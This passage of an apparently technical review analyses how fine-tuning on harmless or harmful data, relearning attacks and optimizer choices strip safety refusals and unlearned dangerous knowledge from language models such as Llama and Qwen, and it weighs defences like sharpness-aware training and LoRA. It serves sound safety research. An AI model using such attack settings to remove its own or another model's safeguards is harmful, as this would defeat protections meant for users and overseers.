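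In the image experiments, as in benign fine-tuning, training on harmless data brings back something that earlier training had suppressed. If safety training leaves the circuits behind the suppressed behavior in place, a language model is in much the same position as the SCRUB classifier.

It is risky to apply the numbers to refusals because the two cases differ. The classifiers had to forget 500 particular images, whereas a refusal is a general response to many kinds of request. The relearning attack on the classifiers took thousands of small steps, while five steps were enough to remove Llama-2's refusals. Unlearning also seems to change each weight less in language models than in the classifiers. Other researchers found that storing an unlearned language model's weights with less precision can be enough to restore what it had forgotten, but when Siddiqui and colleagues tried this on their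 classifiers, it did not bring back the forgotten images.

Work on toxic language is closer to work on refusals. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 and Gemma-2B so that a second network could not distinguish toxic from harmless text using the model's internal activity. Their method, REPO, changed the weights more than the methods they compared it with. GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.51 before any unlearning. Retraining on ten toxic examples raised the score from 0.21 to 0.29 after REPO and from 0.23 to 0.38 after NPO, one of the comparison methods. They attribute REPO's resistance to the erasure of internal features that represent toxicity. But the method designed to erase most again moved the weights most, so the result doesn't show whether the erasure or the larger weight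 change caused the resistance.

Moving a language model's weights far enough to erase what it knows would also take a lot of computation. Weight Distortion repairs the damage by training on nearly all the original data, which for a language model could mean repeating much of pretraining. At its strongest setting, the method Lee and colleagues tested matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on filtered data, but it needed 60% to 80% as much computation.

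## Learning rate, batch size, training length and optimizer

Fine-tuning on the same harmless data can remove much of a model's safety training or very little, depending on the settings of the run. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The model trained with settings from Qi and colleagues complied with 15.96% of 520 harmful requests, while the model trained with a better choice of learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data complied with 4.62%. The second model was no less useful, scoring 4.89 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following, against 4.46 for the first.

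Averaging the weights over the course of training brought the figure down further, to about 3%.

| Fine-tuning data | Standard settings | Best settings found | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.70% |
| Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | 3.08% |
| Ten examples of absolute obedience | 45.77% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages count every answer without a refusal phrase as compliance. The last row is an attack that Qi and colleagues devised. Its training examples contain nothing harmful but teach the model to obey whatever it is told. The attack failed completely under good settings. A developer who wants to keep a model's refusals can use those settings, but an attacker would use the ones in the first column.

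The gains were smaller on WildJailbreak, a harder test that disguises its harmful requests. Better settings lowered compliance from 57.5% to 48.9%, and weight averaging lowered it to 37.3%. The model with the best settings also answered fewer of the test's harmless requests (74.8%, down from 80.5%), so part of its safety came from refusing more requests of both kinds.

### Do gentler settings work by keeping the model close?

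Kim and colleagues explain the loss of safety mostly by how far the weights move, although they call their account an optimization perspective. They suggest that small batches and high learning rates pull the model out of its safety basin. Across their runs, models whose weights moved further complied with more harmful requests.

All the settings Kim and colleagues varied affect how far the weights can travel. One pass through Dolly takes about 900 steps with a batch size of 16 but only 56 with a batch size of 256. They allowed the slower runs extra passes, but five passes at the larger size still take only 281 steps. Gradient accumulation, which they also varied, adds up the gradients of several batches before taking a step, which amounts to using a bigger batch. So the experiment cannot separate the effect of a smoother path from the effect of a shorter one.

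Mixing the original weights back into the fine-tuned ones gives more direct evidence for the distance explanation. An equal mixture, halfway between the two models, apparently complied with under 3% of harmful requests and stayed nearly as useful.

The weight averaging is harder to interpret. At each step, the method computes

new average = a × old average + (1 − a) × current weights

and a was 0.25 in the run that reached 2.70%. The share of the original weights in this average shrinks to a quarter at every step, so after ten steps it is below one millionth. Kim and colleagues say that averaging retains safety knowledge from the original model, but over a run of hundreds of steps this formula would retain practically none of its weights. Either their procedure differed from the formula or averaging helps for some other reason.

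Some of their other results are not explained by distance alone. A penalty on L2 distance from the original weights lowered compliance only from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and left it unchanged on Alpaca. The penalty was strong enough to interfere with learning, since usefulness fell from 4.46 to 3.81 on Dolly and from 4.98 to 4.13 on Alpaca. Clipping, which shrinks unusually large gradients, worked better, lowering compliance on Dolly to 9.62%. Adam already divides each gradient by its typical size, so clipping mostly limits the effect of occasional batches with unusually large gradients. Its benefit therefore seems to come more from changing the path of training than from shortening it.

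The choice of dataset mattered even more than the training settings. After training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another set of ordinary instructions, the model complied with none of the harmful requests, and after 50,000 it complied with 0.19%. It also scored higher on usefulness than the model trained on Dolly.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to every weight of Llama-2 removed its refusals, while its usefulness declined slowly. Over seven billion weights, that noise amounts to an L2 distance of about 335. Kim and colleagues plot distances of up to about 6 for their fine-tuned models. If those are also L2 distances over all the weights, fine-tuning damaged safety while moving the weights roughly a fiftieth as far. Distance may therefore rank runs on the same data fairly well, because those runs move the weights in similar directions, but be of little use for comparing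 movements in different directions.

### Nine treated models at five learning rates

Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate over a thirtyfold range. They trained nine versions of an eight-billion-weight Llama chat model on 1,020 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Each version had been treated with a different published method for removing dangerous biology knowledge or resisting harmful training. A run ended when the model answered more than 60% of 255 other questions correctly, when its ability to predict ordinary text collapsed, or after 510 steps, which is three passes through the data in batches of six.

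At a learning rate of 0.000001, seven of the nine models reached the 510-step limit without getting to 60% accuracy, finishing between 31% and 56%. Of the other two, a model treated with a method called ELM took 120 steps and one treated with RR took 300 on average, though one of the three RR runs probably hit the limit too. All nine models passed 60% at the higher learning rates, in 23 to 70 steps at 0.00001 and 20 to 66 steps at 0.00003.

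Testing only the lowest learning rate would have suggested that most of these methods work. Part of the difference between rates comes from the learning rate itself, because the untreated model also took 93 steps at the lowest rate and 20 at 0.00001. That model started from 48% accuracy, so it had less to learn.

### How far Adam can move a weight

These step counts put a ceiling on how far away the recovered knowledge can have been. Rosati and colleagues used AdamW, whose limit of roughly one learning rate per step follows from its update rule. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

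m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × g²

change in the weight = −η × m / √v

Here η is the learning rate. The full rule also corrects both averages for starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

If the gradient is the same at every step, m equals g and √v equals its size, so the weight moves by exactly η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v, and the weight moves less. A step can slightly exceed η because the two averages cover different lengths of time. With these constants, a step can be at most about 1.2 times η by the 23rd step. Late in a long run, a burst of large gradients could in principle make a step several times η. AdamW also shrinks every weight a little at each step, but the effect is negligible at these learning rates.

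A weight usually moves no further than the sum of the learning rates over all steps. For 23 steps at 0.00001, that sum is 0.00023. The actual limit was lower, about 0.00005, because Rosati and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 51 steps, a tenth of the planned run, and all 23 steps fell within that warm-up.

As with the five-step attack on Llama-2, fast success therefore proves that unsafe weights were nearby. Here no weight had to change by much more than 0.00005. In most directions, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated random noise 200 times as large per weight. The L2 distance between the original and unsafe weights was at most about 4.5.

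Although a fast run can show that unsafe weights are close, a slow run does not prove that they are far away, because the model's weights may have taken an indirect path or barely moved.

### Similar movement at every learning rate

Adding up the learning rates over the training steps is also a rough way to compare recipes. If refusals fail once the weights have moved a certain distance, the sum when they fail should be about the same at every learning rate.

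Rosati and colleagues provide the numbers for such a check, though they did not make it. They trained an undefended Llama chat model on harmful questions and answers until a classifier judged more than 60% of its answers harmful. The run they describe has 1,000 steps, with 100 for warm-up, and the sums below use that schedule.

| Learning rate | Steps until over 60% of answers were harmful | Sum of the learning rates by then |
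|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 293 | 0.00022 |
| 0.000005 | 96 | 0.00023 |
| 0.000008 | 76 | 0.00023 |
| 0.00001 | 63 | 0.00020 |
| 0.00003 | 40 | 0.00023 |

The sum hardly changes even though the learning rate varies thirtyfold. Some of their other harmful runs lasted 2,597 steps. If this one did too, its warm-up was longer and all the sums are smaller. The sums for the four higher rates would still be close to each other, but the sum for the lowest rate would be nearly twice as large.

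The proximity explanation predicts this result, but the other explanation is also consistent with it. When steps are small, training runs with different learning rates follow almost the same path at different speeds, so they would reach any point on that path, near or far, after the same total movement. The result does count against the narrower idea that a high learning rate itself makes refusals fragile. For this model, a higher rate seems only to have got training to the same place sooner.

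The learning rate mattered much more for a model protected with the noise defence. At a learning rate of 0.000001, only 10% of its answers were harmful after 2,597 steps of harmful training. At 0.00001, more than 60% were harmful after 130 steps. Added up over all steps, the learning rates come to about 0.0013 in the slow run and no more than that in the fast run, so the slow run could have moved the weights at least as far.

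The defence may leave a weak gradient that differs from batch to batch, so that small steps mostly cancel out. This is a likelier explanation than such small updates being lost when the computer rounds the weights, because the undefended model learned at the same learning rate. If the steps did cancel out, the run with the low learning rate stayed close to its starting weights, and measured distances might match the behaviour after all. The sum of the learning rates gives only an upper limit on the distance, so it cannot show whether this happened.

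### Training for longer

Researchers disagree about whether more passes through harmless data further weaken safety. Qi and colleagues found that harmfulness was slightly lower after five passes than after one. Kim and colleagues found that the effect depends on the learning rate. At 0.00005, compliance with harmful requests rose early and stayed up, while at 0.00002 it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% as training went on. If the weights kept moving away from the original model at the lower rate, safety improved as the distance grew.

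*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found no such recovery. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca for five passes, and repeated every run with five random seeds. With further training, the models fulfilled either the same raised share of 440 unsafe requests or a larger one. The learning rate was 0.00002 and the batch size was 64, so fairly gentle settings did not protect these models. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions. If they trained the base versions, some of the rise may come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

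Random variation between runs may be one reason why studies disagree. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, two copies of the Llama model that differed only in random seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests. A change of a few points between the first and fifth pass of a single run is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

Fraser and colleagues then kept the questions and settings but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B itself. The damage was much smaller, and with the Dolly questions the model even became slightly safer after one pass. The number of steps and the learning rate were unchanged, so the limit on how far the weights could move was the same, but they may have moved much less. When a model trains on answers drawn from its own probabilities, the gradient averages to zero at the starting weights, so the early steps have no consistent direction. The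 experiment rules out the mere act of running an optimizer as the cause of the damage, but it doesn't show whether the damage shrank because the weights moved in a safer direction or because they moved a shorter distance.

The trend is clearer with openly harmful data. In all 72 defended runs by Zloczower and colleagues, the model trained for three passes over the data and ended more harmful than it began.

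### Comparing optimizers

Rosati and colleagues also trained the ELM model with the optimizers AdaHessian, Sophia and Muon, again aiming for 60% accuracy on the biology questions. AdaHessian and Sophia estimate the curvature of the loss for each weight and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon treats the update to each weight matrix as a whole and evens out its strength across directions.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Steps to 60% |
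|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.000001 | 120 |
| AdamW | 0.000005 | 33 |
| AdamW | 0.00001 | 26 |
| AdaHessian | 0.000001 | 126 |
| AdaHessian | 0.000005 | 66 |
| Sophia | 0.000005 | 36 |
| Sophia | 0.00001 | 60 |
| Muon | 0.00001 | not reached in 765 |
| Muon | 0.00005 | 316 |

Comparing Muon and AdamW at the same learning rate exaggerates how slow Muon is, because the two optimizers use the learning rate differently. Muon rescales its update so that the whole matrix changes by a fixed amount. In its original form, the typical change to one weight in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns is 1/64 of the learning rate. At 0.00005, Muon therefore moves a weight by about 0.0000008 per step, slightly less than AdamW does at 0.000001. At these rates, Muon takes 316 steps and AdamW takes 120, so Muon is about 2.6 times slower. When both use a learning rate of 0.00001, Muon appears at least 29 times slower.

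Sophia caps the change to each weight at the learning rate, as Adam roughly does in practice. AdaHessian has no such cap. It divides by an estimate of the curvature instead of the size of the gradient, so its steps become long wherever the loss is flat. The Muon runs also probably used smaller batches than the main sweep, since three passes through 1,020 questions take 765 steps in batches of four.

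Every optimizer reached the goal at some setting, so relearning does not depend on anything specific to Adam. Beyond that, the comparison gives little evidence about whether unsafe weights are close or easy for gradient descent to reach. A useful test would record how far each optimizer had moved the weights when it reached the goal.

A defence can depend on which optimizer the attacker uses. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), like similar methods, tries to make relearning take longer, and it builds its method around plain gradient descent. In its tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method was less effective when relearning used Adam. The relearned models produced images much like the original model's, and the new method was about as vulnerable as older ones.

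A defence that mainly weakens the gradient would work against plain gradient descent, because its steps shrink with the gradient, but would fail against Adam, whose steps don't shrink. Both optimizers start from the same weights, equally far from the forgotten content, so any difference in how easily they recover it must come from their update rules.

### The optimizer that did the unlearning

The optimizer used before release also affects how well a model resists relearning. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used several optimizers with the same unlearning objectives to make language models forget text from the Harry Potter books. They then retrained the models on forgotten material for 100 steps.

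The models that recovered least came from an optimizer that never computes a gradient. It nudges all the weights in a random direction u, first forwards and then backwards, and compares the two losses:

estimate = [L(w + μu) − L(w − μu)] / 2μ × u

Here μ is the size of the nudge, and the optimizer averages the estimate over several directions. On average, the estimate follows the slope of a smoothed loss, which is the mean loss when random noise is added to the weights. Training then favours weights where small changes don't undo the forgetting.

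Before the attack, the models trained with the gradient-free method had forgotten less than those trained with Adam, so more thorough forgetting does not explain why they resisted relearning better. They were also less useful, so damage may have made them hard to retrain. But a hybrid that alternated between Adam and the gradient-free method kept more of the model's usefulness and still resisted relearning better than Adam alone, so damage is probably not the whole explanation.

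Smoothing may not be the whole explanation either. An optimizer that used gradients but added random smoothing did better than Adam and worse than the gradient-free one. Lang and colleagues suggest that gradient-free training ends in a different valley of the loss. The model's forgetting held steady along the straight line between Adam's solution and those of two simplified gradient methods, but not between Adam's solution and the gradient-free one. However, a barrier between two unlearned models does not measure how hard it is to restore the forgotten text in either one.

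### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) pursues the same goal more directly. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights, while SAM lowers the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them:

minimize over w: the maximum of L(w + e) for all e with length at most ρ

In practice it takes a small step uphill, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

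*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) added SAM to three unlearning methods and found that each became more resistant. In the sweep by Rosati and colleagues, SAM helped one of them, NPO, only slightly. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model unlearned with NPO alone took 40 steps to relearn the biology, and the one with SAM took 43. At 0.00003, the averages were 46 and 63, with wide variation between runs. Flatness therefore added only a few steps for an attacker who could choose the learning rate.

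Flatness can do more when the later training is not trying to undo anything. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for how much fine-tuning raises the loss on pretraining text:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × d² × κ

Here d is the L2 distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of movement. If d is 2 and κ is 0.1, the pretraining loss rises by 0.2. Halving the curvature halves this increase, and halving the distance cuts it to a quarter. The formula assumes that pretraining has brought the gradient close to zero and that the weights do not move too far. In the paper's tests, the formula usually overestimated the increase, especially at high fine-tuning learning rates.

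Watts and colleagues pretrained a language model with 60 million weights, once with AdamW and once with SAM, and fine-tuned both versions on computer code until they had learned it equally well. Fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model. The SAM model had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction, and the researchers attribute the smaller rise to this rather than to the weights moving a shorter distance. In a model with a billion weights, using SAM only near the end of pretraining reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one set of maths problems, but did not help after fine-tuning on music data.

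High learning rates during pretraining had a similar protective effect, even when they made the pretrained model slightly worse. Large steps are unstable where the curvature is high, so they tend to keep the model out of sharp valleys in the loss. During later fine-tuning, however, high learning rates are associated with greater safety loss.

Watts and colleagues measured how well the models predicted general text, not whether they refused harmful requests. The evidence on refusals comes from applying sharpness-aware training during fine-tuning itself. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that both this method and LoRA greatly reduced how much safety Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost after training on 100 harmless examples. After 5,000 examples, the models given sharpness-aware and ordinary fine-tuning both complied with harmful requests at a high rate. LoRA held up better, but its safety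 also eroded as the data grew. If safety behaves like the loss in the formula of Watts and colleagues, lower curvature would only delay the damage, which grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved and so keeps increasing as long as training carries them further away.

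## Harmless training that bends towards safety-critical weights

Training a model on harmless data often weakens its refusals, even when none of the data trains it to comply with harmful requests. Springer and colleagues argue that safety is sensitive to changes along only a few directions in parameter space, and that the first steps of harmless training avoid these directions. On their account, the curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path of the weights into them.

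### What a movement costs

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the log-probability of ideal answers to safety-related requests. They assume that the released model already gives those answers with exactly the right probabilities, so a change in the weights can only make things worse. For a small change Δθ,

safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

This is the formula that links weight changes to KL divergence, but with the Fisher information F computed from safety data alone. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities of answers change as the weights move along v. If they typically change by 10 per unit of distance, vᵀFv is 100. Doubling the distance quadruples the KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum at the starting point and so has zero slope there.

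The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue measures how sensitive safety is to changes along its eigenvector. A small step in one direction can therefore damage safety as much as a large step in another.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the released weights and H the Hessian of that loss. P keeps only the part of a movement that lies in the d most sensitive directions. The condition has three parts:

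- Safety depends on few directions. The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
- The first gradient avoids those directions: |P g| ≤ ε.
- Curvature turns the path into them: |F^½ P H g| ≥ γ, where γ is greater than zero.

After a small step of size η against the gradient g, the new gradient is about g − ηHg, so the Hg term can turn it towards the sensitive directions even if g did not point there. F^½ multiplies the part of a movement along each eigenvector of F by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue, and half the squared length of the result is the safety loss.

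A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Suppose x has no influence on safety, y has a Fisher value of 100, both start at zero, and the loss of a harmless task is −x − xy. At the start, changing y does not change the loss, so the gradient points only along x. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the loss, so training begins to move y too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2.

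At t = 0.1, y has reached 0.005 and the safety loss is 0.00125. At t = 0.2, y is 0.02 and the loss is 0.02, 16 times as much. At t = 0.1 the weights have travelled about 0.1, but moving them 0.005 directly along y would have done the same damage.

### The fourth-power law

The general derivation follows the same steps. Springer and colleagues treat training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously at a velocity of −g. Differentiating the velocity gives an acceleration of Hg, so for short times

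θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

where θ* stands for the released weights. By the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. By the third, the second term contributes a weighted movement of at least ½γt². The safety loss is half the square of that:

safety loss ≥ ½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴ / 8

In the two-weight example γ is 10, which gives 0.00125 at t = 0.1, as before. Doubling the training time doubles t, quadruples the movement into the sensitive directions and multiplies the loss by 16. (The paper's main text also multiplies the result by λ, but γ already includes the sensitivity, and the appendix leaves λ out.)

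The first gradient never avoids the sensitive directions perfectly. If a is the weighted length of its part in them, that part moves the weights by a × t, and curvature overtakes it when ½γt² exceeds a × t, at

t = 2a / γ

Before then, the loss grows roughly as the square of time. The table uses a = 0.1 and γ = 20, which puts the crossover at t = 0.01. It also assumes that both movements are in the same direction.

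| Time | Movement from the first gradient | Movement from curvature | Doubling the time multiplies the loss by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 14.6 |

So even if the theory is right, a measured exponent could fall anywhere between two and four. If the two movements point in opposite directions, they can cancel for a while, and safety can briefly recover.

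### What the proof needs

The law holds only once training has lasted long enough for the effect of curvature to exceed that of the initial gradient, and only until the short-time formula fails. Fine-tuning also slows down as it approaches a solution, so the growth cannot continue for long.

The proof also has a gap, because its formula for the safety loss ignores terms that grow with the cube of the distance moved. Distance grows in proportion to t, so these terms can grow as t³, and at t = 0.01 a t³ term is a hundred times larger than a t⁴ term with the same coefficient. The gap can be partly repaired. KL divergence is never negative, so if the first gradient has no effect on safety at all, the t³ term must also be zero. But moving along g can still change the model's answers at second order, which adds a t⁴ contribution that the proof omits and that could cancel the one from curvature.

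The sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. In the appendix, Springer and colleagues account for this by subtracting from the movement another term that grows as t². The law then holds only if the curvature effect outweighs the rotation.

Springer and colleagues relax the assumption of an ideal starting model, but even their weaker version rules out any small change that improves safety at first order. Real models, however, sometimes become safer with fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues' Llama-2 model complied with none of the harmful requests after training on ORCA's ordinary instructions.

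Gradient flow is a poor description of Adam, which rescales the gradient for every weight. Suppose the gradient in the two-weight example had a steady component along y, a thousandth the size of its component along x. Gradient flow would barely move y, but Adam would move both weights at the same speed. When x reached 0.1, so would y, and the safety loss would be 0.5 instead of about 0.00125. Harmless training with Adam could therefore damage safety even without the effect of curvature.

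Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable under their conditions. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Springer, are more cautious in an abstract that appears under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. They say the three conditions are sufficient for some loss of safety, and they claim fourth-power growth only for the onset of that loss under gradient flow.

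The theory is also less damaging to defences than Springer and colleagues suggest. They argue that keeping updates out of the sensitive directions protects safety only temporarily, which is true if the developer checks only the first gradient. But a developer who blocked every change to y in the two-weight example would keep y at zero, however the loss curved. This defence could fail only if safety came to depend on other weights as x changed. The paper's upper limit on how fast this can happen doesn't establish that it happens.

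### Tests on two small models

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They first estimated F for each weight matrix from the gradients of 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled safe or unsafe. To reduce the computation, they compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. In every layer and every type of weight matrix, a few eigenvalues of F were much larger than the rest.

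A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so part of this result is guaranteed. The steep decline among those eigenvalues is a real finding, but Springer and colleagues did not repeat the calculation for other skills, so the directions may not be special to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that the strongest directions of safety training, taken from weight changes instead of Fisher information, are not special to safety.

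Next, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score for fine-tuned models:

overlap = (R Δw)ᵀ F (R Δw)

Here Δw is the total change to one weight matrix, written as a list of numbers, and R is the random projection. Without the compression, the score would be twice the safety loss that the Fisher formula predicts. They trained both models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

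| Training data | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, LoRA | Llama-3.2, full | Llama-3.2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples picked for their effect on safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
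| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the financial and medical advice had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the ordinary datasets scored substantially lower. The exception was the selected Alpaca examples, which did a lot of damage but did not score clearly higher than harmless data. Springer and colleagues suspect that noise from the random projection or the variety of tasks in Alpaca explains this.

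The maths problems may be another exception. Training on them raised Qwen3's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.98 from openly harmful examples. If their overlap was as low as Springer and colleagues report for ordinary data in general, the overlap score did not predict most of this damage. The score seems better at separating bad advice from ordinary data than at predicting which ordinary data will weaken refusals, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

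Under LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness, although some LoRA models were among the most harmful. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights, so a Fisher matrix calculated before training no longer describes what matters.

They did not measure the fourth-power exponent, because they rated each model only once, after training, and estimating an exponent requires measurements at several times during a run. They also did not measure γ, because estimating the curvature term required too much computation. The overlap score can't replace a measurement of γ, because the score would be just as high if the first gradient had pointed straight into the sensitive directions.

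The score also depends on both the direction and the length of a weight change. Doubling the length quadruples the overlap even if the direction stays the same. Springer and colleagues don't compare lengths, so L2 distance alone might have separated the datasets equally well. Their theory gives a strong reason to doubt distance as an explanation, but this experiment doesn't test that explanation.

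### A slow start and a late collapse

Springer and colleagues think the fourth-power law explains why safety seems to fail suddenly. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked weights and safety while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples with LoRA. They measured how the weights moved along a "danger" direction, the change that training on unsafe answers produces, and scored safety with a separate reward model.

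The model drifted quickly at first, to about 6 units along the danger direction, while its safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Then the drift slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Llama-2's safety score also fell slowly and then quickly, but Llama-3.1's fell more evenly when the model was trained on Alpaca.

The late collapse fits the theory, but the drift doesn't, because curvature should make the movement speed up. This mismatch is only weak evidence against the theory, because the danger direction is not one of the Fisher directions and the run lasted ten passes through the data, probably far beyond the short times that the law covers.

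Their results also suggest that damage can grow faster than the square of the movement. After training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen3-8B had moved about 8 units along a danger direction, and its safety score had fallen from about 5 to 3.8. After 50,000 examples, it had moved about 12 units and the score was −0.3. The second drop is 4.4 times the first, but it would be only 2.25 times as large if damage grew with the square of the movement. The Fisher formula estimates KL divergence rather than a reward score, so the comparison is inexact, but it does suggest that these models had left the region where the formula is accurate.

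A slow start doesn't require curvature in any case. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula in which each step changes the probability of a safe answer in proportion to the learning rate, with no curvature term. One force in it depends on whether the training data resemble the model's safe or unsafe answers. The other is a rebound, which pushes back against the model's current behaviour. Both are multiplied by

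p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability, at a given point in an answer, that the answer will end up safe. This factor is 0.0099 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, so the same force acts 25 times faster on a model that is already wavering. The formula assumes that training examples influence one another in much the same way throughout the run, while Springer and colleagues rely on the geometry changing. A time course alone would not easily tell the two accounts apart.

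### Refusals that survive inside the model

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues also use Fisher information, but examine what happens to it after safety has failed. They argue that after harmless training, a model still recognizes harmful requests internally, but the last stage, which turns that recognition into a refusal, is disrupted.

They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and made two safer versions of each, one trained on 256 extra examples of refusals and the other on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless Alpaca examples for 25 steps. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over two runs.

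| Safety training | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| With 256 extra examples | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| With about 10,000 extra examples | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

General ability suffered less. MMLU accuracy fell from 74.3% to 69.7% for the released Qwen model and from 68.6% to 55.0% for Llama. Llama's drop is substantial, since guessing scores 25%, so the Qwen results are better evidence that refusals are especially fragile.

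Guo and colleagues estimated Fisher information from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and from 100 science questions paired with correct answers. Before the extra safety training, the 64 largest eigenvalues in each weight matrix accounted for 49% of the total for safety and 27% for science. This supports the first part of the Alignment Instability Condition, with the comparison that Springer and colleagues lacked. But refusals resemble one another much more than answers to science questions do, so their gradients would probably be more alike in any model.

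The extra safety training cut the largest safety eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on the 100 harmless examples, curvature fell further in most middle layers but rose again near the output. It rose most in the last layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each word position separately. In this MLP's output matrix, the largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold for safety and 1.2-fold for science.

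Under the fourth-power law, the hundredfold drop in F from flattening should have cut safety loss a hundredfold along the same path, but the flattened models lost their refusals about as easily as the released ones. The result doesn't clearly contradict the law, because the share of harmful answers is a cruder measure than the loss in the theory. But it suggests that curvature at the starting weights is a poor predictor of how safe a model will be after even 25 steps.

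The later rise in curvature may be a result of lost safety rather than its cause. This version of Fisher information averages squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. Those gradients almost vanish when the model gives a refusal a probability near 1, and they grow as that probability falls. Safety training would therefore lower this measure by making refusals more likely, and anything that weakened refusals would raise it. This doesn't explain why the rise is concentrated in the last layers, so the location of the rise is more informative than the rise itself.

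Sharpness-aware training, which seeks flat regions, protected refusals much less than LoRA did, though it should have protected them well if curvature were the main cause. On the released Llama model, it lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 75.4% to 63.3%, while LoRA lowered it to 2.4%. On Qwen, the rates were 32.7% with sharpness-aware training and 4.5% with LoRA. LoRA also left MMLU scores almost unchanged, so it may have worked by altering the model less.

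There is stronger evidence that the model still recognizes harmful requests. Guo and colleagues translated each layer's internal activity into scores for possible next words. In the damaged Llama model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher. Training on ten safety examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to 0%. After an attack with 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

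Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" also cut the rate, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. But that opening could make a model refuse even if it recognised nothing harmful. A better test would check whether harmless requests still got proper answers.

They also copied the safe model's internal activity into the damaged one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones, and they conclude that this layer is the main cause of the change. However, the model computes its first word directly from the final layer's activity, so copying it would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage had occurred. The effect grew with depth, which is better evidence that late layers matter, although copying an early layer also leaves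 the damaged model's activity in place at every other position.

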